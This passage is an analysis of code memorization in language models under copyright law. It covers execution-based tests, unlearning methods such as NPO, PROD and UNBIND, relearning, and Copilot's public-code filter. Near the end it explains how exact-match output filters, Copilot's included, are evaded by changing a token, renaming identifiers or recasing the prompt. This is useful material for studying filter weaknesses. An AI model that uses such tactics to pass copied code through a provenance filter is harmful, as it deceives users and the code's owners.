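The researchers accepted a result only if at least eight inputs worked on the original function, ran at least 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. About 90% of functions (80% for Rust) met these conditions. For one set of Python functions, the share that met them fell from 90.2% to 12.8% when the same Claude model wrote the inputs and supporting code but could not work as an agent.

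A function counted as functionally memorized if the trained model's version behaved the same on at least 80% of the inputs, the reference model's version did not, and the trained model's BLEU score was below 0.75. In the larger OLMo-3 model, 1.0% to 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates for C and Rust. The share was 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller OLMo-3 model and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder.

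Text scores and execution tests mostly flagged different functions. The BLEU score was below the threshold for 92.2% of the functions that matched in behavior, and 66.9% of the functions that matched in text failed the behavior test. Three of the study's examples show how this happens. The scores compare the trained model's version with the original, and the last column is a language model's rating of whether the two contain the same logic.

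| Function | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Embedding | Execution | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Baidu request | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Looking up ratings on Goodreads | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Commission rates in three cities | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model reproduced nearly every line of the Goodreads function but replaced a password-like key with a variable name, so every test failed. A copy can infringe copyright even if it doesn't run, so an execution score of zero would be no defense if the function contained protected expression. The same is true of the other text matches that failed the test.

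The commission function is the reverse case. The model's version has the same rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv as the original, but different code. The original stores the rates in one kind of table and loops through it, while the model's version uses a simpler table and a chain of `if` statements.

But some of the functions in the 92.2%, which the study counts as functional memorization, may be close copies in the copyright sense rather than such rewrites. A copy with new variable names can easily score below 0.75 on BLEU, as the five-token example shows, and its structure may still be protected. Someone would have to read the functions to find out whether any are close copies.

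### Whether leaked logic is an IP violation

Copyright law does not support the broad claim by Meeus and colleagues that if any of their functions leaks, "it constitutes a real-world IP violation". Section 102(b) excludes a function's behavior from protection, and the study's definition selects outputs that behave the same but have less similar text. An owner could still win by showing that the output follows a protected structure, but an execution test doesn't measure structure.

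Trade secret law does protect methods, and the screening instructions resemble its legal test. But the functions came from public code collections, so they were no longer secret. A trade secret claim would be more plausible for a model trained on private code, and Meeus and colleagues note that developers increasingly collect training data from users' coding sessions. An execution test is the right test for that kind of code because it can find a secret method even when the code has been reworded.

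The study's examples suggest that its screening was also unreliable. The screening model was told to reject coursework, but the commission rates match a beginners' exercise from SoftUni, a Bulgarian programming school. Another function, which decides on a speeding ticket using thresholds of 60 and 80 and an allowance of 5 on the driver's birthday, is a well-known problem from the practice site CodingBat. The model also rated the Baidu function 8 out of 10 for sensitivity, although much of that function has to follow the interface that Baidu publishes for its customers.

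Coursework would also explain why the models learned the logic without the wording. Hundreds of students solve the same exercise, so the training data contains many versions of the same rules. In the larger OLMo-3 model's Python results, functions that the model reproduced only in behavior had an average of 83 others in the training data with a similar meaning, but less than one near-copy in text. Functions it did not reproduce had an average of 14 others with a similar meaning. Logic that so many people have written independently is unlikely to be anyone's secret or expression.

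The measurements still show that models can retain what code does separately from how it is written, and that text comparisons miss this. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may come from the trained models becoming better at programming in general, since their extra training covered more than the tested functions. The rate of functional memorization is not a rate of copyright infringement, so a developer shouldn't use it to decide how much code to unlearn.

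### Language models as judges

The agent took about two minutes for each Python function and more than four for each Rust function, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute. They asked language models to rate from 0 to 1 whether two functions were equivalent, and checked the ratings against the execution tests. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the functions that behaved the same while wrongly flagging 1% of those that didn't. Text measures found 26% to 29% at the same false-positive rate.

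Only 1.97% of the functions in this test behaved the same as the original. Among 10,000 functions, the judge would correctly flag about 134 and, with a 1% false alarm rate, wrongly flag about 98, so more than two in five of its flags would be wrong. With differently worded instructions, the same model found as few as 37% of the matches. A developer could use such a judge to choose functions for the slower execution test, but not to prove that any one function matches the original.

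The prompts were about structure, meaning or logic, and none covered whether the shared material was protected. A developer could write a prompt that follows the legal test, but the judge model would still lack the outside facts that filtration often depends on.

### Measures designed around the legal test

Scheffler and colleagues' formula belongs to the comparison step of the *Altai* test. Each side looks for the shortest program that produces the defendant's work, and the formula compares the lengths of the two programs. Both programs may use the agreed background of free-to-use material, but only the plaintiff's may also use the original work.

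The two outputs of the courier module show how this score differs from a percentage. Suppose a token of the file takes about four bits to describe on average. Output A repeats only background tokens, so access to the file saves nothing and the score is about zero. Output B repeats 240 protected tokens, so access saves about 960 bits, less a few to identify the passage. If the signatures turn out to be protected, they leave the background and A's score rises to about 560 bits. B's score stays at about 960 bits, but its percentage falls from 80% to 55% because more of the file is protected.

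The formula also applies to Corbet's example of a translation into Lisp. If the translation is largely mechanical, the score stays high even though the two texts have little in common, because a short program can produce the translation from the original, while the defendant's program has to construct it without the original.

The score has serious practical problems. Scheffler and colleagues warn that one side might hide the disputed work in the background, for example by splitting it into two files that look random until they are added together. A language model would create a similar problem. If the developer persuaded the other side to treat its model as background, and the model had memorized the file, the defendant's program could extract the file from the model, and the score would fall toward zero.

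The method also works poorly for large programs, because a small difference between two very long descriptions is hard to measure reliably. Scheffler and colleagues suggest that the plaintiff narrow the claim to the passages that matter. They leave the threshold for infringement to the courts, although they infer from a case about part numbers for screws that a saving the length of a short phrase is not enough. They found that the formula agreed with the outcome of several famous cases, including *Altai*, but this is weak support. For *Altai*, they started from the court's findings about what was protected, and most of the result follows from those findings.

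Haviv and colleagues propose a set of questions instead of a formula. An evaluator would ask whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal, whether it persists across prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the work. They also want researchers to report what the tester already knew, such as whether the prompts came from the work itself. This approach fits the law better than any single score. Text measures help show whether a similarity is literal, and a model trained without the file helps show whether the output would have arisen anyway. Only the question about protected expression requires someone to filter out the file's unprotected parts first.

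Their suggestion for automating that step is riskier for code. They propose using generative models to estimate how generic a work is, on the theory that material a model reproduces easily probably appears often in its training data and is therefore more likely to be generic. But a model may reproduce a GPL library easily because thousands of projects have copied it, even though its author made many free choices. An auditor using the method would have to check whether programmers copied the other versions from the same file or wrote them independently, since only independent versions are evidence that the code is standard.

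## Choosing what to unlearn and checking the result

If an audit confirms that a model reproduces the courier module, and the developer decides to change the model instead of relying on an output filter, the developer must choose what the model should forget. The target could be the whole file, only the protected segments, or only the programmer's expression. The last option is meant to leave the model able to write a planner that does the same job.

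| Part of the module | Tokens | Whole file | Protected segments | Expression only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License header | 180 | Forget | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Imports, textbook algorithm, input and error handling | 380 | Forget | Keep | Keep |
| Interface signatures | 140 | Forget | Depends on the court | Depends on the court |
| Original structure | 200 | Forget | Forget | Replace with different code that does the same job |
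| Comments and docstrings | 100 | Forget | Forget | Replace with new wording |

Most research on code uses the whole file, which is the easiest target to specify, even though most of it isn't clearly protected.

### Making a file less probable

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and makes a text less probable. It minimizes

loss = log p

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the file's text. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches zero. Unless someone stops the training, it goes on changing the model long after the model has stopped producing the file.

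Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler method. Its loss is

loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the file, and β is a setting, often 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent does. As p falls, the push weakens. Suppose the original model gave each token of a 200-token function a probability of 0.99, and training has lowered that to 0.79. The push is then down to about 2% of its original strength.

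By that point, if the system picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of an exact copy has fallen from about 13% to almost nothing. But each correct token is still the most likely one, so a system that always picks the most likely token would reproduce the whole function. A developer who uses NPO should therefore test the model both ways.

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient ascent, NPO and two methods that teach the model to give a stock reply on memorized files. These methods reached about 90% on the researchers' measure of forgetting, but the models' scores on a general programming test fell by more than 60%. Some models refused to write code, and others repeated line breaks or wrote programs with broken syntax.

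### How PROD builds its target

Jiang and colleagues' own method, PROD, gives the model something else to predict in place of each forgotten token. For every position in the file, it works as follows:

1. Record the probability that the original model gives to each possible next token.
2. Set the probability of the file's actual token to zero, and scale up the others in proportion so that they add up to 1.
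3. Keep only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.8, and scale again. Otherwise step 2 would also raise thousands of tokens that make no sense in that position.
4. Train the model to match the resulting distribution.

The table shows these steps applied to the courier module's line `for rethink in PASSES:`, at the point where the model has written `for` and is about to generate the loop variable's name. The probabilities are invented.

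| Next token | Original model | After step 2 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rethink` | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| `step` | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| `adjust` | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| `p` | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |

The model learns to choose a different sensible name, and the target stays close to the model's original predictions for the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues calculate the targets once, from the original model. When they let the targets change during training, the model tended to collapse into repeating the most common token. An optional setting, α, gives the forgotten token a negative target to suppress it further, but positive values of α also led to collapse, so the default is zero.

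PROD works less well at the end of the same line. Python requires a colon after `PASSES` unless the expression continues, and the original model probably gives the colon a probability close to 1. PROD sets that probability to zero, so the model learns to write something else where a colon belongs. The same thing happens wherever else in the file Python's rules require a specific token, even though nobody can own such a token.

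### What the PROD tests measured

Jiang and colleagues sampled files from The Stack, a large collection of open-source code, and kept 100 for their benchmark. To make the model CodeLlama 7B memorize these files, they trained it for ten rounds on the files mixed with about nine times as much other code. After unlearning, they had the model complete each file from its first half and scored forget quality as 1 minus the BLEU similarity between its output and the real second half. They measured model utility with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests.

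PROD came close to perfect forgetting on all four models tested. The models also kept more utility than any older method preserved at 90% forget quality. The researchers calculated the share of comparisons in which a method at least matched its rival on both forgetting and utility and beat it on one. PROD scored 0.418 and gradient ascent, the next best, 0.153, so PROD was clearly better but met that standard in less than half of its comparisons. Forgetting copyrighted code reduced utility more than the study's other two tasks, forgetting insecure code and outdated library functions. The researchers attribute this to the length of the text that the model had to forget.

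They also tested whether an attacker could recover a file by supplying the beginning of the forgotten text. PROD's output had a similarity of about 0.05 to the original, while every other method's output exceeded 0.3. The test included only models that kept at least 60% of their programming ability, so a method could not do well by ruining the model.

The researchers reviewed the sampled files by hand and removed tests, simple examples and framework templates, keeping files with business logic, algorithms or other substantial content. This is a rough form of filtration, but it only filters whole files. A file with an original algorithm also contains import statements and standard loops, and the benchmark treats those as text to forget.

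A model can therefore score better by forgetting lines that nobody owns. Suppose one unlearned model still writes the courier module's error handling and Dijkstra's algorithm but none of the protected code, while another writes none of the file. The second model scores higher, even though the programmer has no stronger claim against the first and users would probably prefer the first.

PROD did much worse in a later comparison. In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 300 Python files from each of two collections, CodeSearchNet and The Stack, and then tried 14 existing unlearning methods. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, PROD reduced the similarity score by 52.5% on CodeSearchNet but by only 10.3% on The Stack.

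This was not a fair test of PROD, however. Shan and colleagues made only 10 to 13 updates to the model, little more than one pass through the files, whereas Jiang and colleagues made ten passes. They also set α to 0.2, a positive value of the kind Jiang and colleagues had found harmful. The result still shows that a developer can't assume PROD will work with someone else's settings.

### Forgetting only the protected segments

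CodeEraser, the method that Chu and colleagues designed for passwords and email addresses, already divides a file into segments. A scanning tool called detect-secrets finds the sensitive strings, and the training then minimizes

loss = log p(sensitive tokens) − γ × log p(surrounding tokens) + λ × drift

The first term is gradient ascent on the secrets. The second is ordinary training on the code around them, with γ set to 0.5. The drift term, with λ set to 0.1, pushes the model's predictions for the secrets away from the original model's and keeps its predictions on a separate set of code close to the original model's.

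Chu and colleagues found that the method removed most of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's memorization of the secrets and kept at least 99% of its performance, whereas gradient ascent on whole samples kept only 71.44%. Unlearning 32 samples at a time took about 25 minutes. On an older model, performance fell noticeably when the researchers tried 256 samples or more, so a developer with thousands of complaints might not be able to use this method for all of them.

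A developer could adapt the method to copyright by replacing the scanning tool with the sorting that a lawyer has already done. For the courier module, the mask, which tells the training software what to do with each token, would look like this:

```text
FORGET  PASSES = (spare_the_stairs, settle_neighbours, leave_room_for_lunch)
FORGET  """Plan a day that a tired courier would forgive."""
KEEP    import heapq
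KEEP    dist, node = heapq.heappop(queue)
SKIP    def plan_day(self, orders, depot, max_hours=8):
SKIP    # This file is part of Postbag.
```

The 300 protected tokens would go into the first term of the loss and the 380 filtered tokens into the second. Neither term would include the license header. The 140 disputed signature tokens would also be left out, unless the developer reads the law cautiously and marks them as protected too.

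This is a proposal, and no published study seems to have tested a mask based on copyright protection. Shan and colleagues included CodeEraser in their comparison, but they marked the whole passage to be forgotten as sensitive, so its weak result (a 2.4% reduction on The Stack) is little evidence of how well selective masks work.

Comments and docstrings should suit the method best because, like a password, their text can be forgotten without affecting the code around it. The protected structure will be harder to unlearn because it consists mostly of ordinary tokens in an original arrangement. If the mask covers only distinctive names such as `rethink`, the model may reproduce the same structure under new names, which can still infringe. If the mask covers every token in the passage, the model learns to avoid `for` and `return` in places where they belong.

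The second term of the loss also strengthens the model's memory of the filtered lines, word for word and in order, because it trains the model on them. Copying those lines isn't infringement, but reproducing them verbatim and in order would still help the programmer prove copying in fact. A developer could avoid this by dropping the second term and using the drift term to keep the model's predictions on the filtered lines unchanged.

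### Changing the expression but keeping the function

Altai's replacement program did the same job as the old one without the copied code, and it did not infringe. A model could similarly be taught a different way to write the courier planner.

Meeus and colleagues came close to testing this in an appendix to their study of functional memorization. They took 275 Python functions that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model had memorized from its ordinary training data. It could reproduce the text of 65 of them and only the behavior of the other 210. The researchers then tried NPO and three versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text over another. The loss is

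loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(new)/p₀(new)) − log(p(old)/p₀(old))])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the new text becomes more probable and the old one less so, in each case relative to the original model. The three versions differed in where the new text came from:

- **The earlier model.** The text was whatever an earlier version of OLMo-3 wrote for the same prompt.
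- **The model itself.** The researchers sampled its output with extra randomness until it wrote something different enough.
- **A rewrite.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a new function with the same signature.

The researchers measured utility as the average of two programming tests and a check on how far the model's output had changed on unrelated prompts, with the original model scoring 1. NPO and the first version of DPO could bring memorization down to the earlier model's level, but utility fell to about 0.75. The second version of DPO kept utility at about 0.80. Rewrites gave the best trade-off, meaningfully reducing memorization while keeping utility above 0.9.

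However, the rewrites had to do something different from the original. The researchers told Claude to use "entirely different logic" and accepted a rewrite only if it matched the original's behavior on at most 20% of test inputs and had a BLEU score of at most 0.3. They wanted to protect the logic as well as the text, which suits a trade secret claim better than a copyright claim.

A developer concerned with copyright could keep the limit on text similarity but reverse the limit on behavior, accepting only rewrites that match the original code on at least 80% of the inputs. The model would then learn to give users working code in place of the copied code. This might preserve more utility than the original experiment, but nobody seems to have tried it. The developer would also have to check the rewrites for copied structure, since a copy with renamed identifiers can have a low BLEU score.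 Giving the rewriting model only a description of the function and its interface would be safer, because Claude saw the original code and Altai's eight programmers did not.

One result suggests that this target will be difficult to reach. As unlearning progressed, the model's code stopped behaving like the original before it stopped looking like it, probably because changing a single branch can break a function while leaving most of its text intact. This is the wrong order for copyright, because a developer who stopped too early could have a model whose code no longer works but still resembles the owner's.

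### How much forgetting is enough

A forget-quality score of 100% sounds like the ideal, but it can mean that the model has forgotten too much. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only when the goal is to match a model retrained without the forget set:

distance(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Developers can measure the distance in the models' parameters or in their behavior. A retrained model will still get some things right about the missing data, because it can infer them from everything else it has learned. A lower similarity score is therefore not always better.

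This standard suits copyright in code quite well. A model that never saw the courier module would still write `import heapq` and a normal version of Dijkstra's algorithm, but it would be very unlikely to write `spare_the_stairs`. A model that matches it after unlearning loses the protected expression and keeps most of the unprotected elements that a court would filter out.

Shan and colleagues trained comparison models without the 300 files. These models scored between 0.07 and 0.09 on BLEU against those files. Shan and colleagues' method, UNBIND, scored between 0.003 and 0.005, so it avoids even the overlap that would arise without copying. This lower overlap still raises the study's combined score for forgetting and utility. For Qwen on The Stack, UNBIND scored 98.6 out of 100, while the model trained without the files scored 60.0.

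This comparison also changes the assessment of gradient ascent. On the same test, one pass lowered the similarity score from 0.153 to 0.075, slightly below the comparison model's 0.087. The number of problems the model solved fell from 91 to 89 on one programming test and rose from 233 to 254 on another. Much of the damage that Jiang and colleagues found may therefore come from training for too long. But stopping early is not reliable, since the same method on CodeSearchNet left the score at 0.303, more than three times the comparison model's.

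Shan and colleagues left the files out of the comparison models' final round of training, but the underlying models may have seen some of them earlier. With repeated attempts and hints of up to 64 tokens, Qwen's comparison model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from 50 of the 300 Stack files. Those passages may be standard code or code memorized in earlier training, and only standard code can safely stay in the model.

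Chu and colleagues use a standard that takes less computation. They measure how accurately the model predicts the tokens of code it has never seen, and consider a secret forgotten when the model predicts it no better than that. For Qwen, the threshold was 41%, and CodeEraser reduced accuracy on the secrets to 8.5%. Passwords are harder to guess than ordinary code, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. For the courier module, the developer should test comments and structure separately, comparing the model's accuracy on each with its accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind.

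### Removal and suppression

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that researchers often treat as one. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, while suppression stops certain content from appearing in the output. The only sure way to remove data is to retrain the model without it, which is usually too expensive for large models.

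Even removing a work from the training data doesn't guarantee that the model won't output something like it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spiderman and retrains. The new model might still draw Spiderman, because models generalize from the rest of their data. When a retrained model still outputs deleted code, the more likely cause is a copy the developer missed, such as someone's renamed version of the courier module.

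The two goals correspond to different parts of an infringement claim. If a developer retrains without the file and every copy of it, any remaining similarity in the output must come from the user's prompt or from independent creation, so the owner will struggle to prove copying in fact. Suppression makes the outputs less similar but doesn't undo the earlier copying. That can be enough if courts judge the outputs, but it is a weaker answer if a court, like the one in Munich, treats the memorized text in the weights as a copy.

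Most of the methods described here are forms of suppression. Yoon and colleagues put gradient ascent and NPO in that category because both lower the probability of chosen outputs, and the same reasoning applies to PROD. Jiang and colleagues define their goal as output as far as possible from the forget set, and they don't require the forget set to come from the model's training data.

UNBIND doesn't change the parameters at all. While the model runs, it checks the list of numbers, h, that one of the model's layers produces for each token. One direction, w, in the space of such lists separates the forgotten files from other code, and another, v, is a direction in which a change makes the forgotten tokens less likely. If the score a, which measures how far h lies along w beyond the average for other code, reaches a threshold, UNBIND replaces h with

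h − κ × a × v

where κ sets the strength. The method worked very well in Shan and colleagues' tests. The number of files from which an attacker could recover 50 consecutive tokens fell from between 188 and 262 out of 300 to at most two. But the memorized code stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the extra step. A company that keeps its weights private might find UNBIND sufficient. One that publishes them would not.

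### Whether the code comes back

A model can recover forgotten text with further training. According to *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the forgotten material when trained on it again. In a small controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edited model relearned a secret in one to three training steps, compared with two for the unedited model.

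Recovery by training on the file itself is less of a concern because whoever does it already has a copy. The main practical risk is that the developer's next round of training will include an overlooked copy. But if the unlearned model relearns the courier module in one step and a model that never saw it needs hundreds, the unlearned model's weights probably still contained the module.

Recovery through unrelated training is a greater problem, and the evidence on it is mixed. In the experiment with the secret, training on other text did not restore the secret. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested survived further training. Those methods removed knowledge of hazardous biology, and most of it returned within 200 steps. For the older methods, training on Wikipedia text was enough to restore it. General knowledge may be easier to restore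 than one exact string, because a model can rebuild it from related facts. A memorized file is more like an exact string.

Forgotten code may be especially easy for a model to relearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones, but about different people or things, brought the forgotten answers back, while training on the same subject in a different format did not. Programs resemble each other in syntax far more than passages of prose do. Companies also often train a coding model further on their own repositories, which could supply thousands of functions with the same form as the forgotten one. No one appears to have measured this effect for memorized code.

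A company that controls its model can repeat the unlearning after each update. The Gauss-Newton paper suggests storing the parameter change and adding it again, which takes much less computation than starting over. The company would then have to rerun its extraction tests after every update, including updates customers make through its training service.

Those tests should cover more than the original text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* criticizes unlearning benchmarks for focusing on verbatim copying, and reports evidence that a model can pass them while still producing material derived from the forgotten work, such as fan fiction. The developer should repeat the prompts from the original audit and also ask for the courier planner in another programming language. If a Java version has the same passes in the same order, the model may have kept the programmer's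 structure even though its Python output now looks different.

### What else the model forgets

General programming tests are poor at detecting lost idioms. HumanEval has 164 short problems, and a model could keep its score while losing the ability to use a particular library. Shan and colleagues therefore measured how well the models predicted other people's code that resembled the forgotten files. With Qwen on CodeSearchNet, FLAT, a method that trains the model to give a stock reply, raised the prediction error by 29.7% on similar code in the same language and by 23.7% on ordinary code. PROD raised it by 6.2% and 5.3% respectively, and UNBIND by less than 0.2% on both. For most methods compared, the error rose somewhat more on similar code than on ordinary code.

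The effect on library calls is clearest in a study where the target was purely functional. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) had three code models forget outdated functions in eight Python libraries. They included a case only if the original model produced the outdated call in one of five attempts, a check that copyright unlearning also needs because there is no point in unlearning a file that the model can't reproduce. They then tested whether the models still used other functions as before.

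Gradient ascent removed the outdated calls but disrupted other code, while NPO and DPO did less harm but removed fewer of the calls. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on code that the model should keep, gave the best balance. However, Shan and colleagues found that Qwen solved none of the problems in either programming test after 65 updates with gradient difference on CodeSearchNet, although it solved at least as many as before after ten updates on The Stack.

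A developer can make a more specific test from the sorted file, because the 380 filtered tokens cover the ordinary skills that unlearning is most likely to damage. For the courier module, the developer could ask the model to find the shortest route with `heapq`, check that a spreadsheet has the right columns, and report a missing one, each in a program unrelated to deliveries. If the model could do these things before unlearning but not afterwards, the developer has removed code that the programmer never had the right to control.

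## Output filters and attribution

If a model retains the courier module's code, an output filter has to detect that code in the output and either hide it from the user or show where it came from.

### How a matching filter works

Most filters test whether the output shares a long enough run of text with a known file. A typical one works in four steps:

1. Normalize the code. The software splits it into lexemes, the smallest units of a programming language, such as names, numbers and brackets, and discards spaces and line breaks. Some tools also discard comments or replace every name with a placeholder.
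2. Index the known code. The software takes every run of, say, 65 consecutive lexemes in every file, converts the run into a short number, and stores the number with the file's location.
3. Slide a window over the output. The software converts lexemes 1 to 65 in the same way, then 2 to 66, and so on, and looks up each number. An output of 200 lexemes has 136 such windows.
4. If any window is in the index, block the output or show the user the matching file.

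The search must be fast enough not to interrupt someone typing, which limits how sophisticated the comparison can be. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files, while an exact-match tracing tool that Gurioli and colleagues cite takes about 4.5 seconds per query.

### Copilot's public-code filter

GitHub added a filter to Copilot in June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes it as blocking suggestions of at least 150 characters that match public code, ignoring whitespace. Salva, in *Establishing trust in using GitHub Copilot*, gives the threshold as 65 lexemes, or about 150 characters. The two measures don't always match. In its 2021 study of copied suggestions, GitHub counted each symbol as a word, so a 100-character search pattern came to 100 words.

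Copilot checks each suggestion together with the code around it, so a suggestion of a few words can count as a match if it completes a long passage already in the user's file. GitHub says matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

The index covers all public repositories on GitHub.com and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it may also lack new code and code from deleted repositories. If a programmer takes her code off GitHub in protest, the filter may no longer recognize it after the next refresh, even though the model will still have it memorized.

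Other companies offer similar features. Microsoft sells GitHub's matching service to developers who build their own tools on Azure. Amazon Q Developer, formerly CodeWhisperer, has a reference tracker that shows the repository and license when a suggestion resembles open-source training data. Google's Gemini Code Assist cites a source when it quotes from one at length. Hugging Face publishes an editor extension that can check generated code against The Stack, StarCoder's training data. It looks for matches of at least 50 characters, a third of Copilot's threshold, so it can find shorter copies but also produces more chance matches. Some widely used coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, do not appear to have such a feature.

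### Code that agents write

Copilot's filter was designed for suggestions that a person accepts or rejects. Agents edit files directly, often many at once, and the filter covers their edits less well.

Copilot's cloud agent works on a task by itself and submits its changes for review. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the agent would highlight matching code in its session logs, with a link to the original. But the agent doesn't support the Block setting, so a company that chose Block will still receive the matching code and will learn of the match only if someone reads the log.

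GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, and Spark, which builds web applications, may produce matching code even when the setting is Block. Spark does not cite the source of that code, and GitHub does not list the CLI among the products that do. It is unclear whether Block covers an agent that runs inside a code editor.

### Unprotected code that the filter flags

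A filter that compares windows of text has no filtration step, so it treats functionally dictated code like any other code. FizzBuzz is a programming exercise in which the programmer prints a series of numbers but replaces multiples of 3 with "Fizz", multiples of 5 with "Buzz", and multiples of both with "FizzBuzz". This is a standard solution in JavaScript:

```javascript
function fizzBuzz(n) {
  for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
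    if (i % 15 === 0) console.log("FizzBuzz");
    else if (i % 3 === 0) console.log("Fizz");
    else if (i % 5 === 0) console.log("Buzz");
    else console.log(i);
  }
}
```

The function has 78 lexemes and 168 characters without spaces, so it exceeds both versions of Copilot's threshold. A court would probably find nothing in it to protect, because the exercise dictates the words and the tests, and there are few sensible ways to write the rest. Yet in the sample log GitHub uses to explain code referencing, Copilot flags a `fizzBuzz` function and lists two sources, one under version 3 of the GPL and one with no license.

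Interface code causes the same problem. These lines of C prepare a program to accept network connections:

```c
struct sockaddr_in addr;
memset(&addr, 0, sizeof(addr));
addr.sin_family = AF_INET;
addr.sin_addr.s_addr = htonl(INADDR_ANY);
addr.sin_port = htons(port);
bind(fd, (struct sockaddr *)&addr, sizeof(addr));
listen(fd, 10);
```

The code is 68 lexemes long. The operating system's interface determines nearly all the names, and the programmer chose little more than `addr`, `port`, `fd` and the number 10. Even the Federal Circuit's ruling for Oracle concerned copying an interface's declarations, whereas this code only calls the interface.

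GitHub itself wrote in *Advocating for developers to the US Copyright Office* (2022) that identifying the protected parts of code "is not a simple task that lends itself to automation". It was opposing rules that would make hosting platforms scan for infringing files and remove them. According to GitHub, the Copyright Office agreed that automated detection works poorly for software and that people need to review the results.

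False matches do less damage in a coding assistant than on GitHub, where removing a file can break every program that depends on it. Blocking a suggestion only means that the user has to write a few lines. A false reference to a GPL project may do more harm than a blocked suggestion, because a cautious company might rewrite code that nobody owns.

A developer could reduce false matches by ignoring very common text. Gurioli and colleagues' search tool does this by discarding any fingerprint that occurs in more than 0.5% of files. Each fingerprint covers only five characters, so the rule removes fragments of syntax, not whole idioms. Applying the rule to 65-lexeme windows would remove FizzBuzz, but also GPL code that many projects have copied.

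### Protected code that the filter misses

The courier module's most distinctive passage, the `PASSES` list and the `soften` function that applies it, is too short for Copilot's filter to catch. It has 28 lexemes and 123 characters without spaces, so if a model reproduces it in the middle of a different program, no window of 65 lexemes will match. A court might decide that so short a passage is too little to infringe, but unlike the filter, it would consider how important the passage is to the module and not only its length.

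Renaming defeats an exact match even in a long passage. Suppose a model reproduces all 200 tokens of the module's original structure, and each token counts as one lexeme. Two changed names would leave an unbroken run of at least 66 lexemes, which the filter would catch, but three evenly spaced changes would leave no run longer than 50, and the filter would miss the copy. A model could easily make that many changes by replacing the variable name `day` with one from the user's program. The copy would be nearly identical to the original, so it could infringe even if the module had only thin protection. Translating the same structure into Java would leave even less matching text.

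Copilot may do somewhat better than this calculation suggests, because GitHub says that Block also hides a "near match" in most of its products, though it doesn't define the term. A filter could catch all renamed copies by replacing every name with a placeholder, but it would then flag any two loops with the same structure, which would add to the false matches.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) shows that an exact-match filter can miss close copies. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that checked each token during generation and made the model choose another if the token would have completed a 10-token sequence from the training data. The output contained no exact copies of that length, but the model could change one token and then continue the memorized text. Slight changes to the style of a prompt, such as putting it in capitals,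 also produced close copies. The researchers got past Copilot's own filter in a similar way.

Later work supports their conclusion. In the *Great Gatsby* test by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, the model was more likely to produce one of two close variants than the exact passage, and an exact-match filter would have let both variants through. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, used news articles and books to compare filters of this kind with instructions to the model and with unlearning. They also checked whether the model kept the uncopyrightable facts in those texts. None of the methods did best on every measure.

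### Showing the source instead of blocking

For open-source code, showing the source is often a better remedy than blocking the output. GitHub notes that many copyright disputes on its platform are about meeting license terms, such as attribution, and end with a change to the code or its license rather than removal.

If a user sets Copilot to allow suggestions that match public code, it shows the matching code with a link to the file and the name of any license it found. This is more reliable than asking the model where its code came from, since models mostly failed to name copyleft licenses in tests by Xu and colleagues. But the link does not satisfy a license that requires attribution, so the user still has to add the notice and license text to the project.

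Copilot checks an inline suggestion when the user accepts it, but does not check suggestions the user has altered. A programmer who changes a variable name therefore gets no reference, although the edited code may still need one.

The linked repository may also not be the original source. Suppose someone copied the GPL courier module into another repository and labeled everything there with the MIT license. Copilot might link to the second repository, and the user could follow the MIT license exactly and still infringe, because copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge. Sorting the matches by date could help, since the earliest copy is more likely to be the original. GitHub planned to let users sort by license and commit date, but its release announcement mentioned only the matching code, the file and the license. Even the earliest copy on GitHub may come from an older project published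 elsewhere.

When Copilot finds several sources with different licenses, as in the FizzBuzz log, the user has to decide which one matters. A missing license doesn't make code free to use, because nobody then has permission to copy the parts that copyright protects. FizzBuzz probably contains nothing to license, so neither source matters, but Copilot's reference doesn't include that information.

An accurate reference to GPL code may only give a company that sells closed-source software a reason to delete the code. Such a company might want its tool to show matches under permissive licenses and block the rest, but Copilot's setting offers only Allow or Block.

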